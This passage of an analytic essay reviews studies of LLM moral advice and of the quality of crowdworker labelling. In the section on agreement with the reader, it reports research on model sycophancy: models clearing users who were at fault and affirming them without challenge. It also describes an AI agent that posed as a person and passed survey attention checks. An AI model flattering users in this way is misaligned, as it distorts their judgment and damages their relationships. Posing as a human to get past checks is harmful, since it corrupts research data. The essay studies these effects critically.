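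Even at face value, 53.7% is a narrow lead. In the pilot, which used the same dilemmas but far fewer participants, Prolific users chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time. Preferences also varied considerably between dilemmas. The paper's regression implies that a typical participant would choose GPT-4's unlabelled advice about 69% of the time on a dilemma moderately favorable to it (one standard deviation above average), and about 39% of the time on one moderately unfavorable to it, so replacing these 20 dilemmas with 20 others could easily move the average by three or four points. Laypeople in this experiment seem to have found GPT-4's advice about as useful as Appiah's, and there is no firm evidence that they found it more useful.

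### Where reading the advice hurt the AI

On four of the 20 dilemmas, participants who had read the labelled advice chose the AI less often than participants who had read nothing. Meincke and colleagues say sampling error does not explain these reversals. They looked for what the four had in common and found that these dilemmas were less emotional than the rest. One was about moving unattended beach gear, and another about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. On dilemmas like these, Appiah told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

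A model could plausibly have this weakness. Someone who asks whether she may move a stranger's towels probably wants a yes or a no, and a paragraph about balancing respect for property against fair use of the beach would not help her much. The weakness would also fit Appiah's own explanation for the results, that the AI had found a "cultural average", because an average of many views is likely to be vague where those views conflict.

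A more mundane possibility is that people mind a machine's involvement less when the question is about beach gear than when it is about infidelity. If many participants were already willing to ask the AI about the beach, the share who chose it had less room to rise and more room to fall. The researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the results and leave testing it to future research.

### Self-discipline advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5

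All the models in these studies date from 2023 or 2024. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a newer one, GPT-5, and compares its advice and GPT-4o's with comments by Reddit users. The researchers took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a forum for people who want more self-discipline. For each post, they collected the highest-rated comment and another that had scored better than about 90% of the replies. They generated the models' answers in August 2025.

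The 161 raters were Prolific users who said they worked as teachers, therapists, personal trainers, human resources staff or in similar jobs. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but admit that they "may not technically be". Each rater scored and then ranked four answers to each of two posts, without knowing the source of each answer.

Raters scored both models' answers above both Reddit comments on effectiveness, clarity, supportiveness, fit to the person's situation, and whether they would seek advice from the same source again. They also ranked the models' answers higher overall, and by a wider margin when they considered the advice's effects over several months. They preferred the models' answers even though they identified them as AI-generated far more often than they suspected the human ones of being so.

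The answers being compared could differ greatly in length and detail. In one post, a 31-year-old man wrote that he had no job and no real friends, and that fitness was one of the few things going well for him. The top Reddit comment suggested, in a single sentence, that he become a fitness instructor. GPT-4o sympathized with him and then gave five numbered suggestions, including building a routine, reconnecting with people and considering therapy. GPT-4o's answer is more thorough, but the Reddit user's idea is arguably more useful, since it would give the man work, company and a way to help people, which he had said he wanted.

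GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o and scored slightly lower on nearly every quality. Its one advantage was that raters thought it tried a little less to please the person asking. Kumar and colleagues conclude that progress on general benchmarks does not automatically produce better advice. Another possible reason for GPT-5's lower scores is that they ran it with verbosity set to low, which tends to shorten answers, and they mention no such setting for GPT-4o.

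The researchers worried that the original threads might have been in GPT-4o's training data, so they repeated the comparison on 20 posts from November 2025. GPT-4o again scored higher for likely effectiveness, with 5.98 out of 7 against 4.73 for the top Reddit comment. It also scored higher, 5.03 against 3.45, on the statement that the answer focused more on pleasing the person than on objective guidance. These ratings are weaker evidence than the main study because three of the paper's co-authors gave them.

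In a follow-up with 49 raters, the researchers had GPT-5 improve the top Reddit comments and GPT-4o's answers. The Reddit comments ranked best overall when GPT-5 could edit them freely, which suggests that the human ideas were good enough to rank first once a model developed them. But free editing also nearly tripled the comments' average length, from 113 words to 317. When GPT-5 could make only the changes that earlier raters had requested, the comments stayed at about 120 words and ranked last.

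These results provide only a little evidence about moral judgment. A person who cannot get out of bed on time usually has no conflict of duties to resolve. He needs to know what will work, and in principle a researcher could find out by following him for six months. Such a follow-up would not be enough to settle a value question, such as whether to tell a friend's husband about her affair.

### Columnists as a standard of comparison

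A columnist's printed answer has to fit on the page and interest thousands of readers who do not have the problem, so it may not be the best advice the columnist could give. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that he has not read The Ethicist since the experiment, because knowing he could ask ChatGPT instead "has taken the fun out of reading the original". Raters who judge only how useful an answer is to the letter writer do not consider how enjoyable it is to read.

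The second survey by Howe and colleagues made the comparison fairer by limiting GPT-4 to the columnists' length. Nobody knows how the columnists would have done if they too had been free to write 281 words or to reply privately to the person who asked. Columnists also have some advantages, since they can presumably choose letters they have something to say about and spend days on a reply that GPT-4 produces in seconds.

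Neither Howe and colleagues nor Meincke and colleagues report how often the model and the columnist gave the same recommendation. As in the experiment by Garcia and colleagues, it is therefore hard to tell whether raters agreed with a recommendation or approved of how the writer defended it. Even where the model and the columnist clearly disagreed, the ratings would not show who was right. If Appiah told a reader to confess to an affair, GPT-4 recommended keeping quiet, and 60% of raters chose GPT-4, then GPT-4's answer might have accounted for something Appiah missed, or Appiah might have given correct but unwelcome advice. None of these studies had an independent standard of right advice that could distinguish these two possibilities.

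## How style, flattery and knowledge of the source affect the ratings

Suppose two advisers both tell a reader to give her friend a couple of weeks to confess an affair. One writes two blunt sentences, while the other writes three smooth paragraphs, sympathizing with the reader and considering everyone's feelings. Most people would probably rate the second adviser higher. If models usually write like the second adviser, they could beat students and columnists in blind ratings without judging moral questions any better.

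Besides length and polish, a confident or balanced tone could raise a model's ratings, as could agreement with the reader or the reader's beliefs about who wrote the answers.

### Length and polish

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni's team capped the length of GPT-4's answers and varied the line spacing to make the remaining difference in length less obvious. In the pair of answers about the armed robbery, GPT-4's wording was still more formal than the student's.

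In November 2025, *Scientific Reports*, which had published the experiment, printed a reply called *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. The reply attributes GPT-4's apparent moral superiority to style. To test that explanation, a researcher could change the wording of an answer while keeping its reasons the same. For example, they could rewrite the student's remark that the robber's intentions were wrong from the beginning as "the act was premeditated, which increases his culpability". If raters then found the student more virtuous, the wording would be responsible.

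In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia and colleagues disguised text-davinci-002's justifications with shorter sentences and typos, and evaluators did not favor them on personal dilemmas. The researchers took this as a sign that linguistic quality affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems. However, their statistical test also included unedited answers from text-davinci-003, which had a clearer advantage, so the result may partly reflect a difference between the two models. When they examined length and typos directly, neither predicted whether evaluators agreed with an answer. They concluded that such basic features do not affect people's moral reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion about linguistic quality.

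Agreement may be less sensitive to style than other ratings are. A rater can take long words as a sign of intelligence without becoming more likely to agree with the writer's verdict on armed robbery. Garcia's evaluators said only whether they agreed with a verdict and its justification. Aharoni's raters also judged which author seemed more intelligent, and GPT-4 had its largest advantage on that question.

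Studies of preference labels on everyday questions have found stronger links with style. Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, analyzed three existing collections of such labels. They selected pairs of model answers similar in meaning, scored each answer on nine features of style, and estimated how each feature changed the odds that a user preferred the answer. In one collection, ArenaPref, a one-unit increase in "information richness" raised the odds by 89%, which would turn a 50–50 choice into a 65–35 one. More complex vocabulary raised the odds by 27% in ArenaPref and by 46% in another collection, MultiPref.

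Some of these correlations may reflect content rather than style. Information richness, for example, seems at least as much a matter of substance as of style. Chevi and colleagues also measured similarity in meaning with text embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts about similar things. "Tell the husband" and "don't tell the husband" could easily count as similar by this measure, so users may sometimes have chosen an answer for what it recommended.

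The best test of whether length affects ratings of moral advice is still the second survey by Howe and colleagues. Raters clearly favored GPT-4 even though its answers were about as long as the columnists', so length explains little of its advantage over them. Polish may still explain some of it, because GPT-4's shorter answers were presumably as polished as its longer ones.

### Confidence, balance and reasons

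According to Chevi and colleagues, earlier studies found that people may prefer an inaccurate answer if it sounds certain or authoritative, or omits its limitations. In their own results, however, a more authoritative style lowered the odds of preference by 11% in MultiPref and had no reliable effect in the other two collections.

Aharoni and colleagues also worried about confident answers. They warned that people may accept bad moral advice from a model that produces convincing "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech meant to persuade without regard for the truth. Their own editing may have made GPT-4's answers sound more confident than the originals, because they removed its habitual "in my opinion".

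An early version of ChatGPT gave moral advice that fits Frankfurt's definition fairly well. On December 14, 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, rewording the question and starting a new conversation each time (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers call its arguments well phrased but not particularly deep.

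A week later, they showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 US residents and asked for a verdict on a trolley problem, similar to Garcia and colleagues' boxcar dilemmas. The "switch" version is about whether to divert a trolley from five people towards one, and the "bridge" version is about whether to push a stranger into its path. Most people normally approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

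The advice moved verdicts in both versions. In the bridge version, 63% of participants said pushing the stranger was right if ChatGPT had argued for the sacrifice, compared with 25% if it had argued against. Yet 80% of all participants said they would have reached the same verdict without advice, while only 67% thought the other participants would have done so.

The experiment probably overstates the size of the effect. Krügel and colleagues analyzed only the 767 people who could say afterwards both who had advised them and what the advice was. People who had ignored the advice were presumably less likely to remember it, and so more likely to be left out. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it is unclear how far each answer moved people from the verdicts they would otherwise have given. But the direction of the effect is clear, and since contradictory answers to the same question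 can't both be right, a moral answer can persuade people without being correct.

In May 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were what persuaded people, using the bridge problem and two of the same ChatGPT answers (*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 2025). Some participants read the whole answer and others read only the sentence with the recommendation. The researchers credited the advice either to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor". The table shows how many of the 1,269 people who passed the same two comprehension questions thought it right to push the stranger.

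| Advice credited to | Argument included | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

Removing the argument lowered the ratings but made no significant difference to participants' verdicts. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice at 3.95 with an argument and 3.29 without one, and the moral advisor's scores fell by about the same amount. So an argument can raise people's opinion of advice without making them more likely to follow it.

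Krügel and colleagues think people follow advice in a dilemma because it relieves them of a painful choice, and then look for reasons to justify having followed it. Participants may instead have taken a flat recommendation in a survey as a hint about the expected answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the result concerns how people treat advice in general rather than how current chatbots behave. The researchers note that by the time they wrote the paper, ChatGPT reliably recognized the trolley problem and no longer took a side.

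### Agreement with the reader

The best experimental evidence that worse advice can receive higher ratings comes from research on sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but on average the models answered that the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

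They then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had blamed the writer and GPT-4o had not. Each read either an answer that endorsed what they had done or one that agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had modified to be either sycophantic or not.

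Participants in both experiments rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Those who discussed their own conflict with it became about one point more certain, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, at about two points and 1.3 points respectively. The sycophantic answers were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

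For the imagined conflicts, the answers that contradicted the forum received higher ratings. The forum could be wrong, but an answer that leaves out the other party to a quarrel is poor on nearly any moral view. Cheng and colleagues also point out that developers train models on users' positive feedback, so a preference for flattery could make later models more flattering.

Flattery probably had less influence on the blind ratings of newspaper advice, because the raters were reading other people's letters. An answer that told a letter writer she had done nothing wrong did not flatter the raters, though they could still favor answers that agreed with their own opinion of the case. The same is true of annotators who label strangers' questions. Users who rate answers to their own questions are more exposed to flattery.

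### A chatbot and a stranger advising on a donation

Comparisons with Reddit may exaggerate how much more sycophantic models are than people, because arguing is the norm there. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and instead compares models and people in live conversation. It also uses a much newer model, ChatGPT-5.5, than the other studies did.

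The researchers recruited 572 people through Prolific. They entered the decision-makers in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision in a text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and the rest decided alone. Everyone who received advice first stated a non-binding preference. The researchers told people truthfully whether they were talking to a model or a person, so these ratings were not blind.

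Participants rated the chatbot far above the human advisors. Since the questions used different scales, the last column gives the easiest comparison.

| Rating | ChatGPT-5.5 | Human advisor | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 5.82 | 4.45 | 0.98 |
| Trustworthy | 5.64 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Convincing | 5.01 | 3.45 | 0.91 |
| Quality of advice | 3.72 | 2.63 | 0.89 |
| Sycophantic | 5.68 | 4.81 | 0.63 |

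Donations nevertheless did not differ significantly. Participants gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 with no advice. There could still be a real effect. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the chatbot could have done anything from lowering donations by about £10 to raising them by about £1, compared with no advice.

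The advisors' recommendations help to explain why the choice of advisor mattered so little. When the advisors suggested a specific donation, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisors' averaged £35.90. Participants rated the chatbot's advice nearly a standard deviation higher even though it recommended almost the same amount on average. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, so the similar averages didn't come from the model and the human advisors independently favouring the same amount. The researchers think the model moved towards ordinary people's suggestions in conversation because it was accommodating the person it was advising.

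The ratings did reflect some real differences in the advice. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisors wrote 65. The chatbot was also much more likely to share facts about the charity and give reasons for its recommendation, so a participant who wanted to know, for example, what a mosquito net costs had good reason to rate it higher. The human advisors were Prolific users with no particular expertise, and judging by their word counts, many made little effort.

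The chatbot also flattered more. The researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, code the transcripts using a method from Cheng's team. By its coding, the chatbot affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of its conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors. But the human advisors challenged the participant in only 3% of conversations, and the chatbot never did. The human advisors were neutral in the other half of their conversations, and they wrote very little, which makes it easier to stay neutral.

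Flattery probably accounts for only a small part of the chatbot's higher ratings. Participants who found their advisor more sycophantic also tended to rate the advice as better, but the correlation was only 0.25 for the chatbot and 0.32 for the human advisors. If sycophancy raised quality ratings at that rate, the difference in sycophancy would produce a difference in quality of

```
0.63 × 0.29 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations
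```

which is about a fifth of the 0.89 observed. The true share could be larger, because imprecise questions weaken correlations, or smaller, because people may notice more agreement in advice they already like.

### Knowing or guessing who wrote it

Experiments by Meincke's and Garcia's teams found that readers tend to rate a text lower if they think a machine wrote it. This bias works against the models, so it can't explain why they did well.

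Readers still guess who wrote an answer when the labels are removed. Garcia and colleagues found that evaluators used length, typos and words like "I" as clues. Polished writing can therefore lower a model's ratings by revealing that a model wrote it. This was a risk in their study, but hardly one in the study by Aharoni's team, whose raters rarely suspected a machine while judging quality.

Knowing the source can also raise some ratings and lower others. In the 2025 experiment by Krügel and colleagues, participants who had followed reasoned advice rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower than the moral advisor's (2.79 against 3.19 out of 6). But they found the same advice more plausible when it was credited to ChatGPT (4.31 against 3.79). The researchers suggest that people who could not justify following the advice by pointing to ChatGPT's authority persuaded themselves that the advice made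 sense.

Self-deception may explain this, but these figures leave out everyone who rejected the advice. Slightly fewer people followed ChatGPT's reasoned advice than the moral advisor's. If the most doubtful readers rejected ChatGPT's advice, the rest would find it more plausible on average even without self-deception. Among all participants, the plausibility scores were much closer, at 3.95 for ChatGPT and 3.76 for the moral advisor.

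Expectations about machines may have affected the donation study as well. The chatbot's largest advantage was in rationality, which the study measured by asking participants whether they had *expected* "the algorithm's" judgment to be logical and objective. Someone who thinks algorithms are logical could answer yes regardless of what this one had told her. The human advisors' ratings may also have been affected, because only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human. The chatbot's advantage in rationality, trustworthiness and quality remained when Maier and colleagues analyzed only that 64%, so doubts about whether the advisor was human don't explain it.

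### What style leaves unexplained

A defender of the models could reply that clear writing is part of good advice. A person deciding whether to tell her friend's husband about the affair needs advice she can understand and bear to read. If a longer answer is better because it takes the husband into account, raters are right to rate it higher.

This is a good defense of models as advisers, but weaker support for the claim that they would label data better than people. A model labeling preferences outputs only its choice between two answers, so raters' approval of its prose is no evidence that it chooses well. If polish sways raters, it presumably also sways the annotators who supply preference labels.

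Some studies also tried to match style, and GPT-4 still did at least as well as the columnists. Its lead was much smaller when it imitated Appiah than when it matched only the length of the columnists' writing. The smaller lead is consistent with style affecting the ratings, but Appiah may also be harder to beat than most of the ten columnists in the survey by Howe and colleagues.

The main reply to the concern about style is that readers agreed more with the models' verdicts, as well as admiring their prose. The Decoder reports this for Dillion and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3.5-turbo with other Americans, and Aharoni's raters agreed with GPT-4's answers more often than with the students'. Vocabulary alone seems less likely to produce agreement than admiration. But Aharoni's raters said which response, rather than which verdict, they agreed with more. In the robbery example both responses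 condemned the robber, so a preference between them had to come from the reasons or the wording. A model can also gain agreement by reliably giving the majority's verdict. The trolley experiments suggest that some readers may have agreed with a verdict only because they had just read it.

Researchers could rule out this last possibility by asking people for their own verdict before showing them any advice. Maier and colleagues did this, and participants' initial preferences strongly predicted their final donations, whichever kind of advisor they talked to. These participants may have been harder to persuade than the people in the trolley experiments because they had already stated a preference and real money was at stake. They also received milder advice, since neither kind of advisor argued with them much.

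## Speeding, inattention and declining quality in paid labelling

Marcus distrusted the online raters who had preferred GPT-4's advice, because someone who reads quickly may not appreciate a careful reply. The same worry applies to crowdworkers who label data, because they can earn more per hour by reading less, and the people who hire them have only crude ways of detecting this.

Most measurements of how carelessly crowdworkers answer come from psychology and politics surveys rather than labelling tasks. In these surveys, carelessness varies widely between platforms and between groups of workers on the same platform, so a "typical annotator" could read nearly everything or almost nothing.

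### From posting to payment

Suppose a developer wants preference labels for 1,000 pairs of answers to moral questions, including the pair about the friend's affair. It posts them on Mechanical Turk with the single instruction "Choose the better answer" and offers ten cents per pair. *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk* (Kay, 2025) cites a 2016 estimate that 61% of the platform's assignments paid even less. Mechanical Turk's minimum is one cent per assignment, whereas Prolific requires at least $8 an hour and CloudResearch's Connect platform at least $6.50.

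If each answer is 150 words long and the annotator reads 250 words a minute, reading both takes

```
(2 × 150) / 250 = 1.2 minutes = 72 seconds
```

At 10 cents a pair, an annotator who reads each pair in full can label 50 an hour and earn $5, while one who clicks after 20 seconds can label 180 and earn $18. The careful annotator would earn even less than $5, because this calculation leaves out the time it takes to read the user's question and think about it.

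Brief instructions also encourage annotators to rush. An annotator told only to "choose the better answer" doesn't know whether honesty about the affair matters more than kindness, even if they want to do the job well. The developer could write three pages of guidance, but annotators paid per pair would not be paid for the time they spent reading it.

A developer can reject bad labels and refuse to pay for them, but researchers seldom do. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (2026) points out that universities typically expect researchers to pay everyone who finishes, so an account that produces poor data can keep a good record. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, add that workers may avoid anyone who rejects a lot of work. Rejecting answers to moral questions is also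 harder to justify, because the developer can hardly prove that an annotator didn't mean what she said.

### What careless answers look like

Many careless annotators satisfice, which means they settle for the first passable answer. An annotator might read Answer A about the affair, find it sensible, and click it without reading Answer B. Others straightline, giving the same response throughout, or click at random. Kay also describes "bandlining", in which people cycle through a few neighbouring responses, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", to avoid looking careless.

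How much careless labelling harms the data depends on the annotator's habit and the task. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer adds only random error if the developer shuffles the order of the answers. But shuffling doesn't help if she is labelling single passages and marks every one "not harmful", and all her mistakes then go in the same direction. An annotator who skims and picks the longer answer also makes consistent mistakes. If most annotators do the same, the result is a systematic error that collecting more labels won't remove.

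In his 2025 paper, Kay showed that careless answers can be far from random. In surveys he ran in 2024, participants rated 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should disagree with the other, so the ratings should be negatively correlated. The correlation was clearly negative for 21 pairs among 100 participants on Connect, and for 23 pairs among 100 participants on Prolific. Among 400 Mechanical Turk workers, it was clearly positive for 26 pairs. For sleeping soundly and finding it hard to get a good night's rest, the correlation was -0.83 on Connect and +0.49 on Mechanical Turk.

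Random clicking would have produced correlations near zero. The positive correlations mean that many workers gave much the same response to every statement.

### Mechanical Turk since 2015

Researchers became alarmed in the summer of 2018, when several received large numbers of nonsensical answers. They traced many of these to people outside the United States who used rented servers to disguise their location and take surveys meant for Americans. Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues re-examined 38 of their own surveys, with 24,930 respondents, in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (2020). About 20% of respondents in the summer and autumn of 2018 had a disguised or foreign location, but so did over 15% in April 2015, so the problem had evidently been growing for years before anyone noticed it.

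To test whether workers who disguise their location are also careless, Kennedy and colleagues gave 576 workers a survey with five quality checks, such as whether their stated age matched their year of birth. Of the workers with an ordinary US connection, 2.8% failed at least one check, compared with 24% of those who disguised their location and 32% of those who were openly abroad.

Ryan (2020) summarizes this and similar research in *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*. He says fraudulent respondents mostly click through as fast as possible and weaken measured effects by perhaps 10–30%. A real ten-point difference between two groups would then look like seven to nine points.

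Chmielewski and Kucker (2020) provide the better evidence that quality fell, and that researchers didn't simply begin checking harder. They collected data in four waves before, during and after the summer of 2018. During that summer, and to some extent afterwards, more participants failed validity checks, a standard personality measure became less reliable, and well-established findings failed to replicate. Screening out suspicious responses reduced these problems.

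By 2024, ordinary workers were doing very badly on simple checks. Shimoni and Axelrod paid 1,331 Mechanical Turk workers $2 or $2.50 to answer questions about phone use or boredom. The questions included five checks: two arithmetic problems (such as 17 - 12), two obvious truths (such as that a runner who finishes a marathon in extreme heat is likely to be tired), and one obvious falsehood (that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad). Fewer than 20% of ordinary workers passed all five, compared with at least 90% of "Master" workers, whom Amazon selects for their past performance.

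The scoring was strict, since workers who disagreed with the cancer statement still failed unless they chose the strongest disagreement. But the Masters were scored the same way, so strictness alone does not easily explain the gap between the groups.

These failure rates are not directly comparable. In the 2018 survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 6.8% of all respondents failed at least one check. In 2024, more than 80% of ordinary workers did, but those checks were different and probably harder. Mechanical Turk has clearly become worse, but nobody can tell how much worse from these two numbers.

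### Other platforms

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, gave one survey to about 2,600 people from five sources. The criteria for a high-quality respondent included failing no more than one of five attention checks, taking at least three minutes, and connecting from a location that no other respondent shared. Each participant also saw one of three 75-second videos and later had to identify it from short descriptions.

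| Source | Took over 3 minutes | Recalled the video | High-quality | Cost per high-quality respondent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 83% | 52% | 26% | $4.36 |
| Mechanical Turk with CloudResearch's filters | 89% | 82% | 62% | $2.00 |
| Prolific | 90% | 83% | 68% | $1.90 |
| Qualtrics (a survey company) | 79% | 75% | 53% | $8.17 |
| Psychology department's student pool | 82% | 73% | 53% | $0 |

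The video question gives a result similar to the 26% for Mechanical Turk and is a more direct test of attention. The 26% partly reflects the location test, which nearly half the workers failed and which has nothing to do with reading. The video question offered three descriptions, so a person who remembered nothing would be right a third of the time. If everyone who had forgotten the video guessed, about 28% of the Mechanical Turk workers remembered it, compared with about 75% of the Prolific users.

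Most Prolific users met the standard, but about a third did not. The students, who took part for course credit, did worse, so working for money doesn't by itself make people careless.

Some comparisons between platforms come from the platforms themselves. Douglas and colleagues, who took no money from any platform, describe a dispute over one such comparison. Peer and colleagues, who included Prolific's chief executive, ranked Prolific first. CloudResearch's team objected that the researchers had switched off many of CloudResearch's quality filters, and the Prolific team republished the paper with a second study that used them.

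### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

Crowdworkers can now also hand their work to a model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize research abstracts, then checked their keystrokes and text for signs of chatbot use. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. They were unsure whether the estimate would apply to other tasks, because summarizing suits chatbots especially well. A chatbot saves less work when the task is choosing between two answers, which involves no writing, but pasting both answers into ChatGPT is still quicker than reading 300 words.

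Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that could complete entire surveys while posing as an invented person. Running on OpenAI's o4-mini, it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. He also cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% of participants reported using AI to answer open-ended survey questions.

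Westwood showed that an agent can pass, but not that agents are common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that he conflated people who get help from a chatbot, agents that a person sends to a particular survey, and agents that run their own accounts on a platform. An agent with its own account would have to get past identity checks and build a believable history, which Westwood didn't test. The journal that had published his paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

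A 2026 study led by Andrew Gordon, who works for Prolific, tried to count survey responses written by machines. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text that a person probably hadn't written, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Those flagged responses were mostly poor and inconsistent, which suggested that they came from older automated scripts rather than chatbots. The chatbots that Gordon's team tested beat people on nearly all measures of quality.

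Prolific paid for the study and made the detection tool, which outside researchers can't examine. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed entirely by chatbots and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But it might miss a person who pastes in one paragraph from a chatbot. That could partly explain why Gordon's figure is so much lower than the 34.3% who admitted to using AI. Another possible reason is that people who admit to using AI may do so only occasionally.

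Kay's survey also asked participants whether they were a large language model. On Connect, everyone said no. Among the 400 unfiltered Mechanical Turk workers, 37% said yes and 27% answered "English", perhaps because they thought the question was about what language they spoke. Few of those who said yes were probably language models, since a chatbot trying to pass as a person would presumably have said no. These answers seem more likely to have come from people who didn't read or didn't understand the question.

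A dataset of labels doesn't record how annotators chose their answers. If an annotator asks ChatGPT which answer about an affair is better and clicks its choice, the developer records the model's preference as a human one. The label may be better than the one she would have given, but the developer has paid far more for it than asking the model directly would have cost, and an annotator who copies a model can't catch its mistakes. Researchers who compare models with "human" annotators have a similar problem, because the more annotators consult chatbots, the more models and annotators will seem to agree.

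### Why time limits are weak

The simplest defence is to discard choices made too quickly. An annotator who chooses between the two 150-word answers in 20 seconds can't have read both in full, since that would require reading 900 words a minute. But a 20-second limit would still accept anyone who waited 21 seconds. A 72-second limit would exclude far more people, including some who read fast and some who stopped reading an answer because its first sentence recommended something awful.

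Paid crowdworkers don't necessarily rush more than other participants. In their pilot, Meincke and colleagues excluded responses that took less than 20 seconds. These made up 16 of 533 responses from Prolific users (3%), 46 of 309 from unpaid MBA students (15%), and none of the 110 from scholars and clergy. The Prolific users received a fixed payment, so they could have earned more per hour by rushing.

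These numbers don't show that paying people makes them careful. The students differed from the Prolific users in many ways, and each student gave only four or five responses, so about ten impatient students could account for all 46 exclusions. The Prolific users may also have known that they could lose their payment for answering very fast and waited before clicking, since a timer records how long the page was open, whether or not anyone was reading it.

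Slow answers can be suspicious too. Kennedy and colleagues asked four political knowledge questions and told people not to look up the answers. Workers with an ordinary US connection took 30 seconds on average, while those with a disguised location took 135 seconds, probably because many were searching for the answers. In the survey by Douglas and colleagues, Mechanical Turk workers took about as long as Prolific users (a median of 619 seconds against 625) but remembered much less.

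### Why other checks fail

Attention checks work only if careless workers don't notice them. Nearly all of Shimoni and Axelrod's ordinary workers solved the two sums, presumably because a line of numbers stands out in a page of text, and removing the few who got them wrong made almost no difference to the quality of the remaining answers. The two obvious truths caught many more people, but removing those people didn't help much either. To measure quality, Shimoni and Axelrod asked every question twice in different words and correlated each worker's two sets of answers. In the main experiment, the average correlation for ordinary workers was 0.11 before any were removed and 0.16 without those who had failed the sums or the obvious truths, compared with about 0.7 for Masters.

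Kay tried three common checks together: a minimum of two seconds per statement, a limit on repeated answers, and instructions such as "Choose strongly disagree for this item". The checks removed 47% of the unfiltered Mechanical Turk workers, yet 18 of the 27 pairs of contradictory statements still had a clear positive correlation. He then recruited 600 workers who had each completed over 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95%. Before screening, they did as badly as the unfiltered workers. The checks removed 61% of them, and seven pairs were still positively correlated.

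Attention checks can also flag people who are paying attention. Douglas and colleagues describe a check that asked participants to respond to the statement "All my friends are aliens". One participant replied that we are all aliens if there is life elsewhere. The researchers may not have wanted that answer, but the participant had to read the statement to give it.

To catch inattentive annotators, many labelling projects mix in items whose correct label the developer already knows. This works well for tasks like judging whether a passage contains a threat. On moral questions, almost everyone agrees only on easy cases, such as whether it is wrong to rob a man at gunpoint for drug money. An annotator can get those right at a glance and still skim a harder question about an affair. If the developer uses harder cases as checks, it has to decide the right answers itself, and it may then dismiss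 careful annotators for having different moral views.

Repeating an item avoids this problem because nobody has to know the right answer. The developer shows the same pair twice, some time apart and with the order reversed, and checks whether the annotator picks the same answer. This catches someone who always clicks the left-hand answer, but it misses someone who always picks the longer one, because reversing the order doesn't change that choice.

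That leaves agreement with other annotators, which can make careless people look reliable. Suppose 10% of passages are harmful, and two annotators each mark 10% of passages harmful without reading any of them. They will agree on

```
0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%
```

of the passages, and each will also agree 82% of the time with a colleague who labels every passage correctly. (Statistics that correct for chance agreement would expose this pair, but not two annotators who both follow the same shortcut, such as marking every passage with a swear word harmful.) On a value question, the check can also penalize an annotator for being thoughtful. If most people skim the answers about the affair and choose the warmer one, the annotator who stops to consider the husband will look like the unreliable one.

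### How much of this applies to moral labels

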